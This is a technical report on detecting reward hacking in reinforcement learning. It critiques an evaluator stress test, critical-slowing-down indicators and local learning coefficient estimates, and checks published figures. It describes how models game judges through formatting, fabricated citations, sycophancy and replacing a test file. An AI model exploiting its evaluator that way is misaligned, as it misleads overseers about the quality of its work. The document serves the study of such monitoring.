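The Evaluator Stress Test changes the response and checks whether the evaluator's score depends on the right things. If a summary loses much of its score when its bullet points become paragraphs, the evaluator was probably rewarding the bullet points. The equivalent in a simulated physical task is to change the physics slightly. If the agent's high reward disappears, that suggests the agent was exploiting a bug in the simulator.

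For a response y with a judge's score J(y), Akter and colleagues create five versions with different formatting, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points. The versions keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original, because length is an exploitable feature of its own. Another five versions keep the format and change the text, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information. The judge scores all ten. The average loss of score under each kind of change is

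Δ_fmt = J(y) − average J(reformatted y)

Δ_cnt = J(y) − average J(reworded y)

and the share of the loss that comes from format is

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response when G exceeds 0.6. If a summary scores 8.2, its reformatted versions average 7.9 and its reworded versions average 8.1, then G is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, and the test flags it.

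The result means little if reformatting also changes what the response says, so Akter and colleagues automatically check each version for changes in meaning. One model must rate the similarity in meaning between the two texts above 0.85, and another must give a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. Summaries must also keep most of the names and other key entities. About 94% of the reformatted versions and 92% of the reworded ones passed. People who checked 100 samples of each type agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases. The automatic checks matter because the false-positive rate was 6.2% with versions that passed and 18.3% with reformatted versions that failed. Compressed summaries caused the most trouble because the models had difficulty judging whether a much shorter text still said the same thing.

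Δ_cnt is supposed to measure how much the judge's score depends on content, but the audits require the reworded versions to keep the content the same. A good judge should give a paraphrase nearly the same score, which makes Δ_cnt close to zero and G unstable. An honest response that loses 0.02 points when reformatted and 0.005 when reworded has a G of 0.8, well above the threshold, although neither loss matters, so a developer should also require a minimum Δ_fmt. Making the content worse, for instance by inserting a factual error, would better test whether the score depends on it.

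The formula also fails when a reworded version scores higher than the original. In the paper's example of an exploit, Δ_fmt is 0.31 and Δ_cnt is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6, outside its stated range of 0 to 1. If Δ_fmt were 0.10 instead, G would be −5 and the response would pass, even though its whole score advantage came from its format. Setting negative losses to zero would avoid this.

Akter and colleagues also offer a proof that a high G guarantees a gap between the judge's score and the true quality. The proof needs the unstated assumption that the judge never underrates the reformatted version. If the true quality is 10 and the judge gives the original 5 and the reformatted version 4, the judge is reacting to format, but it underrates the response instead of overrating it.

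### What the published figures measure

The paper's main result for reinforcement learning is 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes across 15 environments. The appendix attributes these figures to six detectors, none of which it describes as using a perturbation. One looks for anomalies in the reward, and another for unusual sequences of actions. Two compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a developer without a held-out measure can't do. Removing either of these two lowers the F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, a larger drop than removing any other detector causes.

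An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same precision and recall for the same six detectors and doesn't mention a stress test. It describes a study of 15,247 episodes, but the figures in both versions come from the 2,156 labelled ones. The published version is the one to cite, but its result for reinforcement learning is not evidence that perturbing the evaluator works.

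The evidence from language models is more relevant. Akter and colleagues trained models on four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations, and had three people label each of 1,200 cases. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These figures match the results for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be an average over all eight. The overall figures in other tables, 71.7% and 75.2%, are more plausible.

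Even those figures come from three detectors combined: the stress test, one that tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers the F-1 from 0.734 to 0.694. The stress test also works fairly well with new kinds of perturbation, such as reordering sentences or making formal text casual, where the combined F-1 was 0.709.

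How much the stress test helps depends on the exploit. Akter and colleagues measured the recall of two of the detectors separately:

| Type of exploit | Stress test | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident hallucination | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Fabricated citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

A fabricated citation looks as convincing in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so reformatting doesn't expose it. The correlation detector catches most of these exploits, but it needs people to rate responses, and those ratings are a held-out measure. Without those ratings, the stress test can only find exploits of features that the developer thought to perturb.

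### Where the early warning comes from

Akter and colleagues claim a median lead time of three checkpoints, with the middle half of cases between two and four. Each run has ten checkpoints, so the median lead is about 30% of the run if they are evenly spaced. They measure the lead from the alarm to the point where people prefer the policy's responses less than half the time, which is a late definition of onset.

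The paper's alarm comes from the correlation detector. In the summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last, and the detector raised an alarm at checkpoint 4. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it raised the alarm at checkpoint 3. The paper gives no separate lead time for the perturbations, so the result mainly supports collecting human ratings during training.

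Even these alarms may not have been possible during a live run, because the paper's protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms until the sixth. With a three-checkpoint lead, alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 put the decline at about checkpoints 6 and 7, so a monitor that started at checkpoint 6 would have given at most one checkpoint of warning. The protocol also makes human ratings optional after calibration, although the detector can't calculate a new correlation without them.

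For reinforcement learning, the published version lists an early warning of 2.1 checkpoints. The earlier version reports that, in its main study, the same detectors flagged exploitation an average of 12.3 episodes after it began. Different definitions of onset might explain the contradiction, but the published version doesn't reconcile the two figures.

A rough calculation shows how much warning the stress test might give. Akter and colleagues intervene in training when the detectors flag more than 10% of a batch. With a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%, the detectors cross that threshold once about 5% of responses contain the exploit. In the earlier example, where the odds grow tenfold every 25 steps, this happens around step 69, 31 steps before the exploit reaches half of the rollouts. But if the exploit doesn't depend on format and the stress test works alone, its recall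 is closer to 15%. With the same false-positive rate, it would not cross the threshold until about 43% of responses contained the exploit, only three steps before the halfway point.

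## Look for critical slowing down in the training curves

The Evaluator Stress Test only finds exploits of features that a developer thought to change. Ecologists have a similar problem with lakes and fisheries, which can collapse for reasons nobody has modelled, and some look for warnings in the fluctuations of ordinary measurements. A system whose current state is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. If reward hacking worked the same way, a monitor could find a warning in curves that are already logged during training, without reading any rollouts.

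The theory of critical slowing down is well established and has worked in laboratory experiments. For reward hacking, there appears to be only one reported success, and it is weak evidence.

### Where the signal comes from

Let x be a quantity's distance from its stable value, for example how far the average reward is above or below its trend. A simple model is

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + noise,

where a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise is a fresh random disturbance with variance s². The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between x at one step and x at the next, equals a. If x has variance V, the first term contributes a²V and the noise adds s². While conditions stay the same, V doesn't change from step to step, so V = a²V + s², which gives

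V = s² / (1 − a²).

Both indicators rise as a approaches 1:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation (a) | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, as a multiple of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

At a = 1, disturbances never fade and the state is no longer stable. As a approaches 1, the variance rises slowly at first and then very fast, so most of the signal appears near the transition.

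This works as a warning only if whatever pushes the system towards the transition acts slowly, so that a monitor can collect many fluctuations before a changes much. The disturbances also have to be small, because a large one can knock the system into another state while a is still well below 1. And the transition has to come from a loss of stability. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) adds that the indicators need long records, and that rapid change or noise can cause transitions without pronounced slowing down.

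### Computing the indicators

The monitor first removes the trend, usually by smoothing the curve and subtracting the smoothed version from the original. It then slides a window along the residuals and computes the lag-1 autocorrelation and variance at each position. Published window lengths vary a lot. *Chemical contamination mediated regime shifts in planktonic systems* (2020) uses half the length of the series, and *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) uses a quarter.

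Researchers usually measure the trend in each indicator with Kendall's τ. Across all pairs of windows, τ is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It ranges from −1, when the indicator always falls, to 1, when it always rises.

A high τ can easily occur by chance because neighbouring windows share most of their data. A 400-step curve with a 200-step window produces 201 values, but only two of those windows don't overlap. The monitor therefore needs surrogate series for comparison, which have similar fluctuations but no loss of stability. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) made them for Mediterranean sediment records in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*. They ran the equation above with a constant a, using statistics from the data before each transition. A developer could fit the equation to an early part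 of the run, generate 1,000 such series, and put each through the same procedure as the real curve. If 200 of them have a τ as high as the real one, the rise is only weak evidence that the run is losing stability.

A live monitor has to smooth with past steps only, whereas ordinary smoothing uses the steps on both sides of each point. It also needs a window with a fixed number of steps, because it can't use half the series when the final length is unknown. Shorter windows react faster but give noisier estimates. With 50 steps and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.12, so a reading of 0.7 would not be very surprising.

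Lowering the learning rate, as many runs do gradually, can also produce a false signal. Near a stable point, each training step multiplies the policy's distance from that point by a = 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is how strongly the training signal pulls the policy back. If ηh is 0.1, halving the learning rate raises a from 0.9 to 0.95, which looks like slowing down even though the policy is no less stable. But a lower learning rate also shrinks the noise in each update, so the variance falls by about half in this example, whereas halving h would double it. A monitor should therefore require both indicators to rise.

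Some monitoring advice uses a different kind of variance, the spread of rewards between rollouts at one step. This doesn't measure how slowly the policy recovers, so neither of the following rules tests for slowing down. A tool documented in rlwatch's *reward hacking* warns when reward variance reaches three times its baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends watching for the opposite, a collapse in the spread of rewards within groups of rollouts. It claims that this and other signs, such as falling randomness in the policy's choices, appear 30 to 100 steps before most failed runs visibly break.

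The rule of three times the baseline also has a problem with pass/fail rewards. If a share q of rollouts pass, the variance across rollouts is q(1 − q), which can't exceed 0.25. The variance therefore can't triple if the baseline pass rate is between about 9% and 91%.

### The record in other sciences

The signal has worked best where researchers already understood the system. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached a known point of collapse. In a larger experiment, researchers added predators to a lake, used a neighbouring lake as a control, and saw warning signs before the food web changed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) also lists successes in medicine, including signs of slowing down before episodes of depression and an abnormal heart rhythm.

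Epilepsy is a less encouraging case. Several studies had reported slowing down before seizures, so Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined 2,056 hours of recordings, including 105 seizures, from electrodes in the brains of 28 patients. They compared the indicators in the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. They also shuffled the intervals between seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times for each patient, and counted a brain site only if the real times gave a stronger result than all 19 sets.

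About one site in seven passed, but most of these recovered faster before seizures instead of slower. After further checks, only two or three patients showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2% of their recorded sites. The indicators also followed a strong daily cycle, and similar rises occurred far from any seizure. A training run that repeatedly passes through the same problems could produce a similar cycle, so a monitor should compare each point in a pass with the same point in earlier passes.

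Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a collapse. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a stable state as the bottom of a valley, with random disturbances pushing the system up the sides. Slowing down happens when the valley gets flatter. If the valley instead gets narrower while its sides stay equally high, the system returns to the bottom faster but has less distance to cover before it escapes. Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations that were losing their territory. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half, which would normally suggest growing stability, yet none survived past time 871. A policy whose responses become less varied during training might show a similar pattern.

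Other transitions give no warning, at least in the variable being measured. Boettiger and colleagues discuss a fish population model that includes juveniles, adults and predators. Slowing down appeared only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles. *Tipping Point Forecasting* reports a similar failure with a model of cloud cover, where autocorrelation didn't trend upwards in any variable and variance trended upwards in only one.

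The choice of curve therefore matters in a training run, and a developer may not know which one to watch. Watching all of them makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent curves each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one.

False alarms can also come from real changes that aren't sudden transitions. Boettiger and colleagues describe systems that slow down while moving smoothly from one state to another. Changes in noise can also cause false alarms. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, simulated six systems, each once as it approached a transition and once with only a temporary increase in noise. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two cases no better than guessing, with an AUROC near 50%. Changing the batch size or the mix of problems during training would alter the noise in much the same way.

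Even when a system fits the theory, the data may be too limited for a reliable warning. In a simulated test in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), using variance to detect 90% of approaching transitions also produced false alarms in 49% of stable cases. At these rates, if 5% of training runs were approaching a transition, fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct.

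When conditions change quickly, the point of slowest recovery can also come too late to serve as a warning. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured how quickly a laser recovered from small disturbances as they increased its power. With a slow increase, recovery was slowest very close to the threshold at which the laser can turn on. With a faster increase, it was slowest as the laser was switching on, when the power was already about 6% past that threshold according to their formula.

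### Cases chosen because they collapsed

Researchers often test the indicators on systems that are known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can make the indicators look better than they are. They simulated populations in constant conditions, where nothing was pushing the system towards a transition, but random births and deaths still drove 266 of the populations to collapse. When they computed the indicators on 500 data points from before each collapse, rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these populations than in the simulations as a whole.

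A population collapses by chance only after an unusual run of bad luck. Several steps in the same direction look like autocorrelation, and the long decline increases the variance. A study of collapses leaves out the populations that started to decline but recovered.

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with training runs, because they usually study reward hacking in runs where it occurred. This is another reason to test a detector on repeated runs, including some where no reward hacking occurred.

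Cases chosen because they look abrupt can also have different causes. Dylewsky and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise approaching transitions in a simple model of magnetism, then tested it on other systems. Its AUROC was up to 94% on a vegetation model and 97% on a sea ice model, both of which have known transitions. On abrupt shifts in four large climate simulations, its AUROC ranged from 90% to below 50%. The researchers suggest that many of those shifts did not involve a loss of stability. Likewise, a sudden rise in the exploit rate doesn't show that the honest policy lost stability at that moment.

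### Is reward hacking a loss of stability?

In the earlier two-behaviour model, the honest policy is unstable from the first step whenever Δ, the extra reward for an exploit, is above zero. The indicators therefore have no gradual loss of stability to detect.

Deng and colleagues mention that a policy might discover an exploit by chance during training. The curves give no warning in that case either, because they contain no information about an exploit before the policy finds it.

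Slowing down should occur if Δ starts below zero and slowly rises past it. While exploits are rare, each step multiplies their share by e^Δ, which then plays the role of a. But even this favourable case is hard to detect. Suppose that random variation in the policy creates new exploits at a rate of 0.02% of rollouts per step, and training removes them at a rate of |Δ|. The average share of exploits is then 0.02% divided by |Δ|. With 256 rollouts per step, a monitor would see the following:

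| Δ per step | Lag-1 autocorrelation of the true share | Average share of exploits | Exploits in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.1% | 26 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.2% | 51 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.4% | 102 |
| −0.02 | 0.98 | 1% | 256 |

The autocorrelation rises by a fifth, while the number of exploits rises tenfold. The measured autocorrelation would also be much lower than the true value because each batch is a small random sample. When the true share of rollouts with exploits is 1%, sampling alone makes the measured share vary with a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points. For the measured autocorrelation to reach 0.7, the true share would need a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, as large as its average. A developer who can recognise the exploits would learn more by counting them. Otherwise, the developer would have to rely on curves such as the average reward,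 which changes little when 1% of rollouts contain an exploit.

The forcing may not be slow enough either. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, several models learned to exploit the test file within 100 steps, which is only enough time for two separate 50-step windows.

A more direct test would follow the laser experiment, in which Marconi and colleagues disturbed the laser and timed its recovery instead of waiting for natural fluctuations. A developer could take a copy of a checkpoint, fine-tune it until it used a known exploit in 5% of rollouts, and resume reinforcement learning. If the share fell, the honest policy would be stable against that exploit, and the speed of the fall would measure how stable. If the share grew, the policy would already be vulnerable, even if no exploit had appeared in the original run. The choice of disturbance matters. An earlier attempt to disturb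 the laser through its power supply failed because, below the threshold, this didn't affect the light directly. Results also vary, so Marconi and colleagues averaged over 10 to 100 disturbances at each setting. Training several copies of a checkpoint would take a lot of compute, but the measurement wouldn't depend on noise in the training curve.

### Chauhan's test on reward hacking

Chauhan (2025) reports in the self-published *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* that critical slowing down predicted reward hacking 700 to 2,800 steps in advance, with 100% precision. The report covers maths problems at five levels of difficulty and four ways of rewarding the policy: for the final answer (outcome), for each reasoning step (process), for a mixture of the two (hybrid), and for a mixture that changes with difficulty (adaptive).

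For each level, Chauhan tracked the share of responses that exploited the reward, removed the trend and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window. An alarm went off when it exceeded 0.7. The report gives the step at which exploitation began in each of the 20 combinations of reward and difficulty, and the recall for each type of reward. Together, these imply the number of onsets that the alarm caught:

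| Reward | Steps at which exploitation began | Onsets caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1,100; 1,500; 2,200 | 1 of 3 | 700 steps |
| Process | 8,000 | 1 of 1 | 2,600 steps |
| Hybrid | 2,500; 3,000; 4,500 | 3 of 3 | 1,833 steps |
| Adaptive | 5,000 | 1 of 1 | 2,800 steps |

The alarm therefore caught six of eight onsets with no false alarms, but the sample is small. A detector with a true precision of 61% would get six out of six alarms right about 5% of the time. Similarly, seeing no false alarms in the 12 combinations without an onset is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 22%. The real uncertainty is greater, because difficulty levels within a run share the same policy and so aren't independent.

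The alarm did worst with outcome rewards, where exploitation began earliest and reached 50.6% on the hardest problems. It missed the onset on those problems entirely. Unit tests are outcome rewards, so this is the result that matters most for the coding tasks discussed earlier.

The method also needs a working detector for reward hacking, since its input is the share of responses that exploit the reward. A developer with such a detector could simply raise an alarm when the share passes 1%. Chauhan doesn't compare the two methods or say how high the share was when each alarm went off, so the autocorrelation may not have added anything.

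Some of the alarms could come from a trend that Chauhan's procedure failed to remove. A rising curve has a high autocorrelation because each value is close to the one before it. In the earlier example, the exploit's share goes from 1% at step 50 to 9% at step 75. With 256 independent rollouts per step, subtracting only the average leaves an autocorrelation of about 0.7 over those 25 steps, enough to reach Chauhan's threshold without any slowing down. Subtracting a straight line removes more than 90% of the trend's variance over the same steps, but only about three quarters of it over a 50-step window, because the curve bends more. The report doesn't specify the window length or the method of removing the trend, so a reader can't tell how much of the trend remained.

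An alarm caused by the trend might still be useful, because it would come before exploitation dominated. But it would detect an exploit that was already spreading, and a simple count would catch it sooner. In the example, the batches from step 45 to step 55 would contain more than 20 exploits.

It is also unclear whether the runs behind the table were real training. Chauhan describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the only result from this study that the report labels as real training covers 50 steps with one random seed. The onsets come from runs of 10,000 steps, and the report doesn't establish whether these trained a language model or simulated one. We would expect a simulation with a built-in loss of stability to show slowing down, so it couldn't tell us whether language models do.

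The 50-step result compares the variance of the two main types of reward, which was 0.177 for outcome rewards and 0.0018 for process rewards. Chauhan argues that this 98-fold difference pushes the policy towards shortcuts. But if the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a 23% pass rate alone would give a variance of 0.177. The ratio may depend more on how the two rewards are scaled than on how easy they are to exploit.

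The report also describes 24 runs of 3,000 steps, in which accuracy began to fall between steps 1,500 and 1,667 for all eight types of reward. Chauhan concludes that the timing doesn't depend on the reward, but in the table above it varies a great deal from one reward to another. The two studies may have measured different events, but Chauhan doesn't explain the difference.

### Evidence from other neural networks

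Researchers have found critical slowing down in neural networks, but not as a warning within a training run. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports how long networks of different widths, trained on chorales, took to reach a given loss, the error that training minimises. Narrower networks took longer, and extrapolating the trend suggests that the time becomes infinite at a critical width. This is a comparison between separate, fixed-size networks, so it can't show when one network's behaviour will switch.

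*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2026) examines how a language model's text changes with sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A model with 160 million parameters repeated itself at low temperatures and wrote nonsense at high ones. Near a temperature of 1, between these extremes, the statistics of the text took unusually many words to settle. In partly trained copies of the model, this slow settling appeared after about 100 training steps.

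Here "slowing down" occurs across positions in a text as researchers vary the temperature, and doesn't mean slower recovery from one training step to the next. A model can show this pattern at a temperature of 1 throughout reinforcement learning, whether or not it is about to exploit its reward.

The most careful test of warnings during training was on a useful ability rather than reward hacking, and it didn't use critical slowing down. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. At some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each model suddenly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous word formed first, a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they gained the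 ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe points out that it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. The gradual improvement in behaviour before the jump was essentially uncorrelated with when the jump came (rank correlation −0.03). This is a bad sign for methods that rely on early changes in behaviour, though reward hacking could be different.

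Howe also tested a general-purpose signal, computed from the network's internals without any labels, on small networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, it raised false alarms on new runs that never generalised. It had largely been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure, which were meant to shift when the networks generalised.

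These failures showed up because Howe included runs in which the event couldn't happen. In one set of language-model runs, Howe removed all repeated sequences from the training data, so the models had nothing to learn the ability from. In another set, the ability still couldn't form, but attending to the previous word was useful for a different reason. The internal component formed anyway, and the original warning rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed the false alarms.

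A developer could test critical slowing down in the same way. In the SimHack coding task, for example, supplying a fixed run_tests() that the model can't replace would close the main loophole and leave the rest of the task almost unchanged. If the autocorrelation of the average reward rises just as much in those runs as in runs with the loophole, the rise comes from ordinary training and not from an approaching exploit.

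## Estimate the local learning coefficient across checkpoints

Critical slowing down would show that the current policy is losing stability. But in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, even a stable solution can suddenly be replaced by a more complex one once there is enough data to justify the extra complexity. The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, which a developer can estimate from a saved checkpoint and the training reward, without a list of exploits or a second evaluator. If the switch to exploitation is this kind of change, the estimate should shift.

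Only one published study appears to have tested this in reinforcement learning. The estimate jumped when the policy's behaviour changed, but there is no evidence that it jumped first, and the reward in that study had no loophole.

### Counting the solutions nearby

Let w* be the parameters at a minimum of the loss, L. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ by how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter:

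V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ as ε → 0,

where c is a constant. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor, which matters much less.) Suppose there is one parameter, w, and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second valley has a flatter bottom, so more of it remains when the tolerance shrinks.

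| Loss | Number of parameters | λ | Shrinkage in volume when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | 2 | 1/2 | 10-fold |

At an ordinary minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction and each of the d parameters contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because many changes to their parameters leave the output the same. The last row of the table is an example: a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct multiplier is 1. Doubling one parameter and halving the other leaves the output the same, so only one direction affects the loss.

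λ is also a measure of description length. Each time the tolerance halves, it takes λ more bits to say where the acceptable parameters are.

λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but every measurement is made at a finite scale, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that someone has to choose that scale. The choice can change the estimate. For a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ is 1/2, but at tolerances above about 0.00000001, the w⁴ term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4.

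### Why learning might come in stages

Bayesian learning doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It gives every possible set a weight, which after n examples is proportional to e^(−nL) times a starting weight. The total weight near a minimum is then roughly e^(−nL) multiplied by the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

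F = nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest F has the most weight. The first term grows faster with n than the second, so a simple solution with a high loss can have the most weight when n is small, but a complex solution with a lower loss will outweigh it once n is large enough.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 20. They have equal weight when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 15 / 0.05, or 300. This happens near n = 2,300.

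| Examples (n) | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 | about 10²³ to 1 for the simple one |
| 2,000 | 238.0 | 252.0 | 1.2 million to 1 for the simple one |
| 2,300 | 268.7 | 269.8 | 3 to 1 for the simple one |
| 2,600 | 299.3 | 287.3 | 170,000 to 1 for the complex one |

Around the switch, the odds change tenfold about every 53 examples. As in the earlier two-behaviour model, the log-odds change steadily even though the visible change is abrupt.

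This result is about Bayesian learning, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the best understood way to learn with models of this kind. Gradient training instead follows a single path through the parameters, and it can't jump to a distant solution just because that solution has become preferable. Applying the theory to a training run therefore requires assuming that sudden changes along the path correspond to the Bayesian switches.

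Support for this assumption comes mostly from supervised learning. Lau and colleagues describe 2023 research in which a small network's loss fell in steps during training while the coefficient rose in steps. Later work found similar changes in transformers, the type of network behind language models, as they learned to use information from earlier in a text. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), these studies show that changes in the coefficient correspond to qualitative changes in behaviour.

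### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly when a network has millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the parameters at random and checking how much the loss goes up:

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint).

The sampler draws parameters w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours parameters with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. β and γ set their respective strengths. The estimator follows from the definition of λ. If the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows as ε^λ, and the sampler weights each point by e^(−nβε), where ε is its excess loss, then the average excess loss is λ / (nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, with a loss of w² and nβ = 100, the average excess loss is 0.005 and the estimate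 is 0.5.

The sampler itself resembles ordinary training with two additions. At each step it moves down the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the parameters slightly back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise. The results depend heavily on its settings:

- **Step size.** If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push it too high or crash the calculation. Lau and colleagues recommend a size at which a standard check would accept 90 to 95% of the steps. Their guide says to increase the step size when acceptance is too low, but this must be a slip, since large steps are what cause the rejections.
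- **Length.** The sampled loss climbs at first and then levels off, and only the level part counts. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain of samples.
- **Strength of the pull, γ.** If it is too weak, the sampler can wander off to a better solution, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.
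- **β.** The theory suggests 1 / log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often use other values because the sampler behaves better.

No single step size works for every experiment. The five experiments listed in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differ by up to a factor of 300.

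The pull also affects which directions count. Suppose the loss in one direction is hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The true contribution to λ is 1/2 whatever the curvature, but the estimator returns

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, the contribution to the estimate is 0.05 at a curvature of 0.02, 0.25 at 0.2 and 0.45 at 2. In practice, the estimate therefore mixes complexity with ordinary sharpness, and a monitor can compare checkpoints only if it uses the same settings for all of them.

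Tests on deep linear networks give good evidence that the estimator can work. λ can be calculated exactly for these simplified networks, and Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate for up to 100 million parameters. On an image classifier, where the true value is unknown, they could only compare estimates with each other. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum led to a lower estimate, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases, so the estimate reflects differences that the loss doesn't show. But changing the learning rate during a run could also change the estimate without changing what the policy does.

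Sampling takes a lot of compute. In the learning-rate experiments on the image classifier, Lau and colleagues took 3,000 sampling steps after every 1,000 training steps, using batches four times as large as the training batches. The monitoring therefore processed about 12 times as many images as the training.

### From loss to regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with the regret, G, the best achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward. The weight of a policy becomes e^(−nG), where n is now the number of rollouts.

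Reinforcement learning has the extra difficulty that the policy generates its own data, so the data change as it learns. Elliott and colleagues handle this by reweighting old rollouts. If the policy being evaluated is twice as likely as the old policy to produce some rollout, that rollout counts double. They then prove that the free energy has the same form as before, nG + λ log n, and that two policies have equal weight when

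n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

The proof requires that no possible rollout earns more than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This holds when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. The proof needs a further condition for policies at a local minimum that isn't the best one overall, and a developer would have to verify it case by case. An honest policy about to switch to a more rewarding exploit is at such a minimum, because it isn't optimal for the proxy reward.

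The honest policy may not be at a minimum, because it is unstable from step zero in the two-behaviour model. Strictly, a policy that is not at a minimum has no local learning coefficient, although the sampler will still return a number.

### The cheese experiments

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in an 11-by-11 gridworld where a mouse moves one square at a time and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks with each step by a discount factor γ (unrelated to the sampler's pull). With probability α the cheese is on a random square, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. They used a network with 15 convolutional layers as the policy and trained it with a plain policy gradient. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

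Training moved through a few recognisable stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Phase 2b | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Phase 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

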